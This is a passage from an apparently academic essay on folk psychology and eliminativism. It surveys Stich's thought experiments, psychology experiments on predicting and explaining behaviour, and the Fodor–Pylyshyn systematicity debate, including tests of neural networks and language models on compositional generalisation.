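Functionalists defended folk psychology differently. They define a mental state by its causal relations to perception, behaviour and other mental states, so creatures made of quite different materials can share it, and there need not be one brain state for each belief. Churchland replied that an alchemist could have defended alchemy in the same way. Alchemists held that a spirit called mercury makes metals shiny and easy to melt. When chemists found no such spirit, an alchemist could have said that "ensouled by mercury" means tending to shine, to melt when heated, and so on, and that chemistry could never replace alchemy because many materials can be in that state. Churchland also argued that imitating the surface properties of intelligence might be the wrong way to make a machine intelligent, just as imitating the surface properties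 of gold was the wrong way to make gold.

Jackson and Pettit (1990), in *In defence of folk psychology*, thought the functional definition helped defend folk psychology. The Taj Mahal has no beliefs because it doesn't satisfy the theory. They argued that we have unusually strong evidence that people do satisfy it, because the theory is purely about functions. The strength of that evidence depends on what the theory requires. Watching people can show us whether they act as believers would, but not whether a separate inner state corresponds to each belief.

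Critics also accused Churchland of refuting himself, because he seems to believe that there are no beliefs. He answered that this accusation assumes the theory in dispute. In the same way, he said, people who thought living things contain a vital spirit could have told a sceptic that if there were no such spirit, he would be dead and his denial would mean nothing.

### Stich's replicas and Mrs T

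Stich (1978), in *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*, relied on a thought experiment rather than a list of failures. He imagined that somebody had just made an atom-for-atom copy of him. If you ask either man whether he has ever tasted a Château d'Yquem 1962, he says yes. Stich's belief is true, but the copy's is false, because the copy has only just come into existence and has never tasted any wine. Stich assumed that a true belief and a false one can't be the same belief. Yet the same things are happening inside the two men, and they behave in the same way. He thought that explanatory psychology should treat exact replicas alike, so it can't explain either man's answer by his belief that he has tasted the wine.

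In another of his examples, a man is frozen, shipped to Iceland and thawed a century or two later. The man still thinks it is the twentieth century and that there are strawberry farms nearby. His brain is exactly as it was, but these beliefs have gone from true to false.

Stich did not claim to have shown that there are no laws about beliefs. A defender could say that each ordinary belief consists of something the replicas share plus a relation to the world, and that psychologists need only the shared part. Fodor argued this way in 1987, using his notion of narrow content, and offered "to give Stich everything except what he wants". Stich doubted that the shared part would be a belief, since by itself it refers to nothing and is neither true nor false. In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, Stich (2011) added that most everyday generalisations about belief would probably not be true of the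 states that computational psychologists recognise.

Both premises of the replica argument have lost some support. Jones and colleagues mention that Stich was no longer sure that psychology must treat replicas alike. Hewson reports experiments in which ordinary people's judgements fitted a "narrow" account of belief, on which replicas can share beliefs, better than the broad one Stich attributed to them. If that is right, the scientific principle conflicts with some philosophers' idea of belief rather than ordinary people's.

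Stich gave a different argument in his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*. It concerns Mrs T, an elderly woman he had known as a child. The assassination of President McKinley in 1901 had shocked her when she was young. Late in life she gradually lost her memory. When asked what had happened to McKinley, she would still say he was assassinated, but she could not say what an assassination is, or whether McKinley was alive or dead.

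Most people would hesitate to say that Mrs T still believed that McKinley was assassinated. But if Fodor is right about inner sentences, "McKinley was assassinated" may still have been in her belief box, and she could even have drawn new conclusions from it. If someone had told her, "If McKinley was assassinated, he was buried in Ohio," she might have concluded that he was buried in Ohio, without knowing that this meant he was dead.

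Stich traced our hesitation to the way we ascribe beliefs. On his account, saying that someone believes that *p* means, roughly, that she is in a state similar to the one that would normally cause us to say *p* sincerely. How similar it has to be depends on why we are asking. A nurse testing Mrs T's memory might say that she remembers the assassination, while a historian looking for a witness would say that she doesn't. Stich thought this dependence on context was harmless in conversation but unsuitable for science. Comparing people with ourselves also makes it hard to describe those whose minds are very unlike ours, such as small children and people with brain damage, because none of our sentences fits their states well.

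Stich therefore proposed a syntactic theory of the mind, which sorts mental states by their form and their causes and effects, and ignores what they are about. Psychologists can assign forms to brain states only if the causal interactions between the states match the formal relations between sentences. Stich stresses that a form is not a shape a surgeon could see in the brain. Under this theory, psychologists could say that one of Mrs T's states still produced the answer "He was assassinated" but no longer interacted with her other states as it used to. They would not have to decide whether it was still a belief about McKinley's death.

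One way to resist this is to adopt Fodor's theory of content, which allows Mrs T to have kept her belief because it makes what a symbol means largely independent of what she can infer from it. Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, notes that on this theory a child could have the concept of a father while giving no sign of understanding "male" or "parent". The theory is consistent, but it is hard to accept that someone who can't say whether an assassinated man is dead still believes he was assassinated. A simpler reply is that belief comes in degrees. Mrs T clearly believed in 1901 that McKinley was assassinated, even though there is no exact moment at which she stopped believing it.

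A psychologist who leaves out content and sorts states only by form might also have to explain each witness to Pylyshyn's car crash separately, because the witnesses may encode what they saw in different forms.

### From success to truth

Defenders of folk psychology can point to its success. Fodor remarked that if you want to know where his body will be next Thursday, mechanics is no use, and the best way to find out is to ask him. De Brigard (2007), in *What Was I Thinking?*, sets out the argument behind such remarks:

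1. Folk psychology is a theory.
2. It is successful.
3. If a theory is successful, it is true.
4. Therefore, folk psychology is true.

The argument for the third statement is that it would be a miracle if a false theory kept getting things right. Churchland rejected the second statement, though he granted that folk psychology predicts a good deal. De Brigard points out that Churchland must also assume that every true theory is successful in order to conclude from folk psychology's failures that it is false. A true theory might fail because nobody knows how to apply it.

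The third statement is too strong, since sailors can steer by earth-centred tables. Repeated adjustment might explain why such tables work, but false theories have also made surprising predictions. In the early nineteenth century, Augustin Fresnel treated light as waves in the ether, an elastic substance supposed to fill all space, which physicists no longer think exists. Siméon Poisson worked out that Fresnel's theory implied a bright spot in the middle of a small disc's shadow. He thought this was absurd, but François Arago tried the experiment and found the spot.

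Physicists kept much of Fresnel's mathematics, however, because light does behave like a wave. So a theory's success may show that it has some structure right, even if it is wrong about what has that structure. For folk psychology, this supports a weaker conclusion than Fodor's. Actions probably depend on something that varies with what people have seen and been told, and on something that varies with what they need and pursue. That could be true even if nobody has sentences in the head.

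This fits Dennett's view that beliefs are real patterns in what people do. Dennett pointed out that nobody in the dispute denied that folk psychology is useful, and complained that Fodor had given no argument that its usefulness shows there are inner states with definite contents. Still, he thought Fodor's realism was worth trying as a bold first hypothesis, and compared it with research on genes. Biologists learned much by treating Mendel's genes as simple stretches of DNA, though what they learned may show that nothing exactly fits the classical description of a gene.

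Horgan and Woodward thought this gave up too much. Dennett had earlier called beliefs and desires idealised fictions, and a fiction can't cause a woman to pick up an umbrella. His later account of them as patterns partly answers this objection, but it is still unclear whether a pattern in her behaviour can cause that behaviour.

Even if folk psychology is false, eliminativists need a further argument to conclude that beliefs do not exist. Stich and Ravenscroft treat the claim that folk psychology is seriously mistaken as only one of several that eliminativists make. Ancient astronomers were badly wrong about the stars, but the stars exist, unlike the phlogiston that chemists once believed in. In *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996), Stich gave up his earlier argument for eliminativism, partly because philosophers have no agreed account of when a theory's mistakes mean that the things it posits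 do not exist.

### How well people predict each other

Fodor and Churchland disagreed about how successful folk psychology is, but neither of them counted its successes and failures, as some psychologists have. The best-known result comes from Stanley Milgram's experiment on obedience, published in 1963. Forty men came to Yale University for what they thought was a study of memory. An experimenter told each of them to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage in thirty steps from 15 to 450 volts. The other man was working for Milgram, and the shocks were fake. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and soon afterwards he fell silent.

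Milgram had described the procedure to fourteen Yale psychology students and asked them how a hundred Americans would behave. On average they thought 1.2 would go all the way to 450 volts, and none guessed more than three. In fact 26 of the forty men, or 65 per cent, did. Milgram also consulted 39 psychiatrists, who expected about one person in a thousand to give the highest shock.

Later experiments have found similar obedience, at least at lower voltages. Jerry Burger reported in 2009 that 70 per cent of his participants were ready to continue after 150 volts, the point at which the other man demanded to be let out. Dariusz Doliński and colleagues found in 2017 that 72 of 80 people in Poland pressed every button up to 150 volts. But Milgram's comparison may not have been quite fair to the forecasters. When he questioned his participants afterwards, only about 56 per cent said they had fully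 believed the shocks were painful. Some of the others may have gone on because they suspected a trick.

Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul van Lange (2012) ran a study without shocks. An experimenter in Amsterdam told students about a sensory-deprivation study that had made earlier participants panic. He then asked the students to write an enthusiastic statement encouraging others to take part. They could comply, refuse, or report him to an ethics committee. The researchers described the situation to a separate group of 138 students and asked what they and others would do.

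| Response | Forecast for oneself | Forecast for other students | What 149 students did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied | 3.6% | 18.8% | 76.5% |
| Refused | 31.9% | 43.9% | 14.1% |
| Reported him | 64.5% | 37.3% | 9.4% |

People did very badly at predicting behaviour in these experiments, but the belief-desire generalisation may not have been at fault. The forecasters may have applied it correctly but underestimated how much people want to avoid a confrontation with someone in charge. Their lack of detail about the experiment probably doesn't fully explain the error. In 1979 Günter Bierbrauer showed students a re-enactment in which one of Milgram's participants obeyed to the end, and the students still underestimated how many others would do so.

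People make a similar mistake about requests for help. Francis Flynn and Vanessa Lake (2008) asked students how many strangers they would have to approach to get five questionnaires filled in. The students guessed about twenty but needed only about ten. They seem to have overlooked how awkward it is to say no. Once we know the results, we can easily explain them by what people wanted. Critics call folk psychology empty because such explanations come so easily, and for the same reason a forecast is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards.

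More recent studies have asked people to forecast the results of many experiments. Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2021) tested 54 programmes meant to get about 61,000 American gym members to exercise more. Neither laypeople nor experts could tell which programmes would work best, and on average they expected effects about nine times too large. In a study by Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues (2020), 233 people without a doctorate in psychology read short descriptions of 27 published findings. They guessed whether other researchers had replicated each finding, and were right 59 per cent of the time.

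Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope (2018) found more accurate forecasts. They asked people how various payments and appeals would affect the effort that others put into a tedious typing task. The forecasts matched the results fairly well, and online workers ranked the payments and appeals about as accurately as academic experts did. Wanting money is a familiar motive, so it is perhaps unsurprising that people are better at predicting its effects. All three studies concern differences between groups, though, and someone could be poor at guessing which message will slightly increase gym visits but still know that her sister won't go on a Sunday.

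### How well people explain themselves

Other experiments test whether people know why they did something. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected many of them in "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977). In one of their own, they asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers tended to prefer those further to the right. From left to right, the pairs received 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of the choices. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

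In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and then named a detergent. Those who had memorised "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide, but they tended to explain this by saying it was the best-known brand or their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour by drawing on shared ideas about what usually causes such behaviour. Outside observers who only read about an experiment often suggested the same causes as the participants. This fits Sellars's story, in which Dick first learns to explain himself in the same way Tom explains him.

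The stocking experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. A shopper may have looked from left to right and liked the last pair best. If she says she chose it for the fabric, she may be right about her reason and wrong only about why the fabric appealed to her. People are also not always bad at reporting what influenced them. Adam Morris and colleagues reported in 2025 that people choosing between options with several features could say fairly accurately how much weight they had given each feature.

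In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested whether people would give reasons for choices they had not made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but on three of the fifteen trials he used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. People noticed at once on only 13 per cent of these trials. Counting those who said later that they had suspected something, they detected no more than about a quarter of the switches. When they did not detect the switch, they explained the choice as their own, and some mentioned earrings that only the rejected woman was wearing. The researchers called this choice blindness.

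The same group later found the effect with the taste of jam and with political opinions. In a 2013 study of Swedish voters, people noticed at most 22 per cent of the questionnaire answers that the researchers had secretly changed. Andrés Rieznik and colleagues found the effect in Argentina in 2017, but also found that people were much harder to mislead about answers they had given with confidence.

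These experiments test explanation rather than prediction. Someone who praises the earrings on the face she was handed can't be reporting what made her choose the other one. People also gave similar reasons for switched and unswitched choices, so they may have invented some of their reasons for the unswitched ones too. But none of this shows that the original choice had no reason. She may have wanted to pick the prettier face, believed that it was the one on the left, and forgotten a few seconds later which face she had picked.

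Stich drew a stronger conclusion from related work. In 1970, Michael Storms and Nisbett gave people with insomnia a placebo. Those who were told it would make them more alert said they fell asleep sooner than usual, apparently because they blamed the pill for their restlessness. But they did not report reasoning this way. Stich suggested that one system in the mind might control what people say while another controls the rest of their behaviour. If so, no single state would influence both, though we expect a belief to. Horgan and Woodward thought that he, like Churchland, was demanding too neat a fit between folk psychology and what lies underneath it. The experiment was also weak evidence, since other researchers who tried it later in the 1970s did not get the same result.

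### Kept appointments

Philosophers who praise folk psychology usually have much duller successes in mind, such as people turning up where they said they would. De Brigard imagines that someone agrees to meet him at three o'clock and then forgets. He thinks blaming folk psychology for this would be an exaggeration, since the same person kept an appointment the week before. But one remembered success doesn't show how often such predictions are right.

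Clinics do record missed appointments, and a 2018 review of 105 studies by Leila Dantas and colleagues found that patients failed to attend 23 per cent of the time on average. If we predict that every patient will come, we will be right about three times in four, which is useful but less impressive than Fodor's airport example. Forgetting, which is not among Churchland's six conditions for action, explains some of the failures. A 2013 Cochrane review of trials found that attendance rose from about 68 per cent without a reminder to about 79 per cent with a text message.

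Psychologists rarely study behaviour that is easy to predict. If everyone does what everyone expected, the experimenter has no differences to explain and probably nothing to publish. Milgram's study became famous because forecasts of how participants would behave were so wrong. The published record therefore probably makes folk psychology look worse than it is. Philosophers' favourite examples have the opposite effect.

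As with Fodor's flight, the rule that people usually turn up would also predict most kept appointments. To separate this rule from folk psychology, an experimenter could tell half the patients that their appointment had moved from three o'clock to four, and give the other half an equally long message about parking. The rule alone gives no way to predict who will come at four, but anyone who knows what the patients believe and want can make a good guess. Nobody has run this experiment, probably because the result is so easy to predict.

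## Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument against neural networks, and the tests since

Churchland expected neuroscience to replace folk psychology, and in the mid-1980s some people thought neural networks might be the start of a replacement. Interest in the networks grew quickly after 1986, when David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues published two volumes of network models. This work is known as connectionism. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn named Churchland among its admirers and argued that networks of the usual kind could not explain how people think.

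Fodor and Pylyshyn disagreed with the modellers about whether the representations in neural networks have parts. Both sides accepted that the models included representations. Rumelhart and McClelland had said that their models were about internal representations, and modellers routinely label parts of a network with what those parts stand for.

### Two ways to draw a conclusion

A symbol machine can infer "John loves Mary" from "John loves Mary and Bill hates Mary" by following a rule to write down P whenever a string has the form "P and Q". A simple network can make the same inference with two nodes, one for each statement, and a connection that passes activity between them.

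Both machines reach the right conclusion, but the symbol machine's longer string contains the shorter one, and its rule works for any two statements joined by "and". In the network, neither node is part of the other. The label on one node contains the label on the other, but the labels are there to help us understand the network, as McDermott had warned, and it would run the same way without them.

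Fodor and Pylyshyn used this contrast in an argument with roughly these steps:

1. People who can think one thought can usually think others with a related structure, and people who can draw one inference can usually draw others of the same form.
2. The best explanation is that thoughts have parts that can recur in other thoughts, and that mental processes respond to how the parts are put together.
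3. A network either lacks representations with such parts, or has them because it implements a symbol system.
4. So networks may tell us how the brain carries out symbolic operations, but they are not a rival theory of thinking.

The traditional argument that thoughts have parts was that thought is productive, meaning that there is no limit in principle to the number of thoughts a person could have. Rumelhart and McClelland doubted this. They pointed out that people can barely understand "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", so perhaps our ability to build sentences inside sentences is rather limited. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that people do better with more time or a pencil and paper, which suggests that the limit lies in memory. People also easily follow the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, even after a rat, a cat and a dog have been added. This answer is reasonable,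 but it still relies on imagining people with unlimited memory, and Fodor and Pylyshyn preferred an argument without that assumption.

They therefore relied mainly on systematicity. Someone who learns English from a phrase book might memorise "John loves Mary" without knowing how to say that Mary loves John, because each line can be learned without the others. Native speakers do not have such gaps. The usual explanation is that they know a pattern, a name followed by "loves" followed by a name, and both sentences fit it. The words must also mean much the same thing in both sentences, a requirement called compositionality. Idioms do not meet it, since knowing "kick" and "bucket" does not help anyone understand "He kicked the bucket". Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the same explanation must apply to thoughts. If thinking that John loves Mary involves inner symbols for John, loving and Mary, a mind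 that can do it already has everything it needs to think that Mary loves John.

Inference seems to be systematic too. We do not meet people who can infer "John went to the shop" from "John and Mary went to the shop" and from a similar sentence about four people, but not from one about three. It would be easy to wire a network with this gap, since each statement has its own node and each inference its own connection.

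Training a network of this simple kind to respond correctly to "John loves Mary" strengthens the connections from the node for that sentence, but has no effect on the node for "Mary loves John", if there is one. A modeller could always include both nodes, but Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that this would only stipulate the fact they wanted explained. The modeller would still need a mechanism to explain why every naturally occurring mind that can represent one can also represent the other.

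Fodor and Pylyshyn had less evidence that minds never have such gaps than their confidence suggests. They thought animals were systematic too, so that an animal that could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle could also learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They said they were "prepared to bet" on this but cited no experiments. They also allowed for exceptions, such as an animal that responds to the outline of a predator as a single unit.

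### What follows about beliefs and desires

Systematicity concerns which thoughts a person can have, not which ones she accepts. A woman may believe that John loves Mary and be sure that Mary does not love him, but to be sure of this, she must be able to think of Mary loving John. She can also hope for it, fear it or wonder about it. A person who can take one attitude to a proposition can usually take others to it, and can also take them to related propositions.

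Shared parts would also help to explain the belief-desire generalisation. The toy program that dials 911 relies on them when it matches its desire to part of a belief. If the belief and the desire were two nodes without parts, there would be nothing to match, and the network would need a separate connection for each useful pairing. With twenty possible actions and fifty possible goals, there are a thousand beliefs of the form "If I do this, I will get that", and each would need its own link to a goal and an action. People seem to manage without having these links set up in advance. A passenger who has just learned that a red handle stops the train can use it at once if she wants the train to stop.

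A system without structured representations could still have systematic abilities, so a lack of structure alone does not show that it has no beliefs or desires of the human kind. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) give an example in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. They imagine minds whose language has only four sentences, for example "John loves John", "John loves Mary", "Mary loves John" and "Mary loves Mary". A mind could store these as a list of four items without parts, which might be the most efficient method for such a small language. Having all four would make its abilities systematic, even though its representations have no structure. Goodale and Mascarenhas add that a list does not explain why every such mind has all four sentences and not, say, three.

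A gap in a creature's abilities also does not show that it has no attitudes. Suppose an animal can represent that a hawk is chasing it but not that it is chasing a hawk. It lacks some of the thoughts humans can have, but it might still flee because it believes that a hawk is after it. Perhaps it holds this belief in a reduced sense, as Mrs T perhaps held her belief about McKinley.

The inference also depends on what beliefs are. If Fodor is right that they are relations to inner sentences, a system without inner sentences has no beliefs. For Dennett, who requires only a reliable pattern in behaviour, the list of four sentences could be enough for belief. So the 1988 argument does not by itself show that an unstructured system believes nothing. It does give us reason to be surprised if such a system behaves as though it had all the related attitudes a human would have, and to look for hidden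 structure when one does.

### Chalmers and the missing exception

The review *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) presents the 1988 argument as a dilemma. Either networks cannot combine words and ideas as people do, or they can, but only by implementing a symbol system. Most replies tried to describe a network that avoids both outcomes. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had already made many attempts to represent structure, so whether to represent it could not be the main point of disagreement.

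Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, thought the argument's logic was flawed. Fodor and Pylyshyn had examined a network in which each node stands for one thing, then claimed that their conclusion would still hold if each thing were represented by a pattern spread over many units. If this were right, no network could have structured representations. But engineers can build a symbol-processing computer out of network units, and Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed that such a network would have structured representations. Chalmers compared them to a scientist who proves that life cannot arise on any planet and, when someone mentions the Earth, says she meant any other planet. If nothing in her proof exempts the Earth, the proof is flawed, and a corrected version might exempt Mars too.

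He argued that the mistake was to extend a point about single units to patterns of units. If the same single unit always represents John, the network can represent "John loves Mary" only by switching on the units for John, loving and Mary, and it would represent "Mary loves John" in the same way. But if a pattern spread over many units represents John, that pattern can vary with whether he loves or is loved.

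This means the argument does not show that a network must be a symbol system to have structure. But Goodale and Mascarenhas defend a weaker version that survives Chalmers's objection. They argue that nothing about being a network explains why networks behave systematically, even if they do. Chalmers himself wrote that movable patterns allow structured representation without guaranteeing it.

### Binding a name to a role

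Paul Smolensky worked out precisely how a pattern can vary with a role. Smolensky, in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), represents both names and roles as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and binds a name to a role by multiplying them. Take these four, chosen to keep the arithmetic short:

- John = (1, 2)
- Mary = (3, 1)
- lover = (0.6, 0.8)
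- loved = (0.8, −0.6)

If we just add John to Mary, we get (4, 3) whoever loves whom. To say that John is the lover, we instead multiply each of John's numbers by each of the numbers for the role. This gives four products, and each is the activity of one unit. We do the same for Mary and the role of being loved, and then add the results unit by unit. (A fuller version would also bind "loves" to a role of its own.)

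| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Mary as loved | 2.4 | −1.8 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| "John loves Mary" (sum of the two rows above) | 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| "Mary loves John" (same method) | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.2 | −0.4 |

The two sentences now have different patterns, and we can find out who does the loving. We multiply units 1 and 2 by the numbers for "lover" and add, which gives 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1. Doing the same with units 3 and 4 gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The result is (1, 2), which represents John. If we use the numbers for "loved" instead, we get (3, 1), which represents Mary.

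The method recovers the names without error because the two role vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other. Any name can go into either role, so a network built this way can represent "Mary loves John" if it can represent "John loves Mary". But the network has to be large. If each name is a vector of a hundred numbers and each role a vector of ten, a simple sentence needs a thousand units. Putting that sentence inside another, as in "Bill thinks that John loves Mary", needs ten thousand, because the network has to multiply by a role again.

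Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that the parts of such a pattern are not really there, so they cannot cause anything. When somebody writes "John loves Mary", the word "John" is on the paper and can affect a reader. In Smolensky's network, unit 1 has a single activity of 3. It does not have separate activities of 0.6 and 2.4, and countless other pairs of numbers also add up to 3.

This seems too strict. Physicists explain how a boat drifts by adding the push of the wind to that of the current, though the boat makes only one movement. Similarly, putting a different name in the role of lover would change what later units receive. A better question is whether Smolensky has given an alternative to symbols or a way to implement them. His network is systematic because he designed it to let every name combine with every role. Goodale and Mascarenhas note that Smolensky agreed that it takes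 considerable ingenuity to produce systematicity in a network.

### Changing a sentence without unpacking it

A symbolic program that turns "John loves Michael" into "Michael is loved by John" first takes the sentence apart. In *Syntactic transformations on distributed representations*, Chalmers (1990) tried to do it without that step. He used five names and five verbs, which allow 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 active sentences, each with a passive counterpart. An encoding network, of a kind Jordan Pollack had invented, learned to compress each sentence into a single pattern of activity and to restore the sentence from the pattern. Chalmers then trained another network to turn the pattern for an active sentence directly into the pattern for its passive, without recovering the words.

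Chalmers trained the network on 75 pairs and tested it on the other 50, and it got all of them right. But he had already trained the encoding network on all the sentences. When he also held sentences back from the encoder, accuracy on new sentences fell to 65 per cent.

The experiment is good evidence that a network can use the structure of a sentence without extracting the words one by one, which Fodor and McLaughlin had denied was possible unless the network merely implemented a symbol system. It is weaker evidence that the network was systematic in the way people are. The experiment used only five names and 75 training pairs, so each name had almost certainly appeared in training both as the person who loves, hits or betrays and as the person loved, hit or betrayed. A harder test would use a name that had appeared in only one of these roles.

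### Do symbols explain systematicity?

Critics of the 1988 argument also turned it against its authors. Kenneth Aizawa, for one, argued from the 1990s onwards that symbol systems do not explain systematicity either, because a symbol system need not be systematic. Compare two small grammars:

- A sentence is a name, then "loves", then a name. The names are "John" and "Mary".
- A sentence is a subject, then "loves", then an object. The only subject is "John" and the only object is "Mary".

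The first grammar yields four sentences, while the second yields only "John loves Mary", although both are systems of symbols with parts. So structured symbols permit systematicity but do not guarantee it. To explain why people are systematic, one must also assume that their minds use something like the first grammar, and a connectionist can make a similar assumption about networks.

Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that symbol systems are systematic by default. A designer can block some combinations only by dividing the names into separate categories, which makes the system more complicated and needs a special reason. They mention that Steven Phillips and William Wilson were dissatisfied with this answer and used category theory, a branch of mathematics, to identify the symbol systems that have to be systematic.

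The appeal to defaults has some force when there are many names, because a grammar that treats them all alike is then much simpler than one that tracks where each may go. With two names there is little difference. Even if one grammar is simpler for a theorist to write down, we would need evidence that minds or brains favour simple rules before concluding that evolution or learning produces it. Symbol systems probably still have an advantage here, but it is smaller than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed.

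Supporters of the language of thought have since looked for other evidence. In "The Best Game in Town" (2023), Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum listed six features of a language-like representation. It has separate parts, which keep their identity when they change roles. It applies predicates to things, as "loves" applies to John and Mary. It contains logical elements such as "not" and "or", it can be used in many kinds of inference, and its contents can be abstract. The three philosophers argued that these features turn up together in research on adult vision, on infants and animals, and on quick, unreflective judgement.

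They also discuss an experiment by Nicoló Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues (2018) with infants aged 12 and 19 months. The infants saw two objects whose tops looked alike. A screen hid both, and a cup scooped one of them up so that only its top showed. Then the other object came into view. When the cup turned out to hold the wrong object, the infants looked longer, as if they had reasoned that the cup held one object or the other, and not the one in view, so it must hold the remaining one. It is impressive that they did this before they could talk about it, but the result alone does not establish a language of thought, because an infant could also keep track of two objects and two places without having a symbol for "not".

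This argument is less all-or-nothing than the 1988 one. The three philosophers treat the features as a cluster, so a mind or a machine might have several and lack others.

### From "jump twice" to coloured discs

By 2018, networks could translate whole documents, and Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether they had become systematic. In "Generalization without Systematicity" they trained networks to turn simple commands into sequences of actions, so that "run twice" becomes RUN RUN. The results depended heavily on which of the roughly 20,000 commands they left out of training. The table gives the accuracy of the best network in each test.

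| Commands kept for the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need longer sequences of actions than any in training | about 21% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after the network had seen "turn left" alone | about 90% |
| Combinations with "jump", after the network had seen "jump" alone | about 1% |

The networks had learned "run twice" and "look twice", and they had learned "jump", but they could not carry out "jump twice". Fodor and Pylyshyn had described a similar kind of gap thirty years earlier. "Turn left" was much easier, probably because the networks had already been trained to combine that action with others, in commands such as "walk left". Lake and Baroni did not give people the same tests in that paper.

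Five years later, Lake and Baroni published a training method in *Nature* and presented it as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They made up many small languages in which some nonsense words stand for coloured discs and others are instructions for arranging them. In one language, "fep" might mean a red disc and "blicket" might mean "repeat the last thing three times", so "fep blicket" means three red discs. In each training episode, the network received examples from a new language and an unfamiliar phrase to interpret. After about 100,000 episodes, they stopped adjusting the network's connections and gave it new languages.

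This time Lake and Baroni compared the network with people. Twenty-five people worked out the meanings of phrases from a few examples, without the network's long training, and were right about four times in five. The network did about as well, and it made some of the same kinds of mistakes when its training included human answers. Lake and Baroni described a version trained only on correct answers as perfectly systematic.

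Two later groups tested the published networks. Goodale and Mascarenhas gave the "perfectly systematic" version the same examples that Lake and Baroni had, but tested it on 100 new phrases, each with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 of the phrases, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25.

In one of the failures, the correct reading is easy to work out. In this language, "x surround y" means x, y, x, while "x after y" means y followed by x. So "red surround blue after blue thrice" should produce three blue discs followed by red, blue and red. The network gave this answer in only 46 per cent of 4,320 trials. Another 24 per cent of its answers would be right if the words were grouped as "red surround (blue after blue thrice)", but the rest fit no reading. Lake suggested shuffling the examples, in case their particular order had caused the errors.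 Accuracy rose to 64 per cent, but the order would not matter to someone who understood the rules.

The network's accuracy also depended on which colour was meant by the word it had seen only by itself. With the original order, the network was right 62 per cent of the time when that word meant green and 16 per cent when it meant yellow.

The network had more serious trouble with new rules. Its training included only rules that produce two to eight discs. It could not learn a word that means "repeat nine times", or even one that means "repeat once", which only requires leaving the disc as it is. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new networks without any rules that produce four discs, those networks could not reliably learn "repeat four times", even though their training included rules that produce three and five.

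Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, re-examined Lake and Baroni's test episodes and found that in 179 of 200, the combination of rules had already occurred in training, ignoring which nonsense word stood for which rule. The network could therefore have relied partly on remembered combinations. They also ran every question ten times. In the three worst episodes, the network was right 41, 52 and 54 per cent of the time, and in the worst it confused a word for "twice" with a word for "thrice". These were the lowest of 200 scores, so they show that the network can fail on Lake and Baroni's own test but not how often it does.

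Neither group gave its new questions to people. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better, and say the method's supporters should check. An adult who can learn "repeat three times" could almost surely learn "repeat once". The long phrases are less certain, because Lake and Baroni's participants made many mistakes on theirs. Without a direct comparison, we cannot say that people would do much better on the 49 phrases where the network sometimes or always failed. Lake and Baroni do not appear to have published a reply to *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*.

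Even perfect scores on behavioural tests would not fully answer the 1988 challenge. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Woydt et al., 2025) emphasises that, for Fodor and Pylyshyn, compositionality is a property of a system's internal representations, not its behaviour. Woydt and colleagues accept evidence for it either from looking inside the network or from testing its behaviour very widely on problems unlike those in its training. They note that some researchers have found circuits inside language models that seem to carry out symbolic operations, but leave open whether systematic reasoning might emerge from scale.

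### The newest language models

Both sets of retests concern a small network from 2023 whose vocabulary is a few nonsense words and colours. The nearest result for a language model is in Lake and Baroni's supplementary material, where OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 58 per cent on their task, clearly worse than the human participants. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and neither Goodale and Mascarenhas nor Woydt and colleagues tested a newer language model, so their work does not show whether the newest ones fail in the same way.

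There is some reason to expect improvement. Woydt and colleagues thought the 2023 network was at a disadvantage because it had to answer at once and could not first work out a rule, check it against the examples and correct it. They saw language models that learn to reason at length before answering as an important advance towards this. Such a model can write down "blicket means three times" and then apply the rule to each word in turn.

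If it succeeds that way, Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that the written rule is made of symbols with parts, and that the model reads and rewrites it much as a symbol machine does its tape. A result would count against their argument only if the model did as well without writing anything down, on phrases and rules well outside its training, and people took the same test.

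## Whether a network stores beliefs one by one, from 1990

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) asked whether a network can hold separate beliefs at all, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) had asked whether the thoughts in a network have parts. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that if human memory is a network of a certain kind, people have no beliefs. They took no view on whether human memory is such a network, and pointed out that anyone who finds eliminativism preposterous can instead use the argument as a reason to reject such networks as models of memory.

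### Two reasons to go to the office

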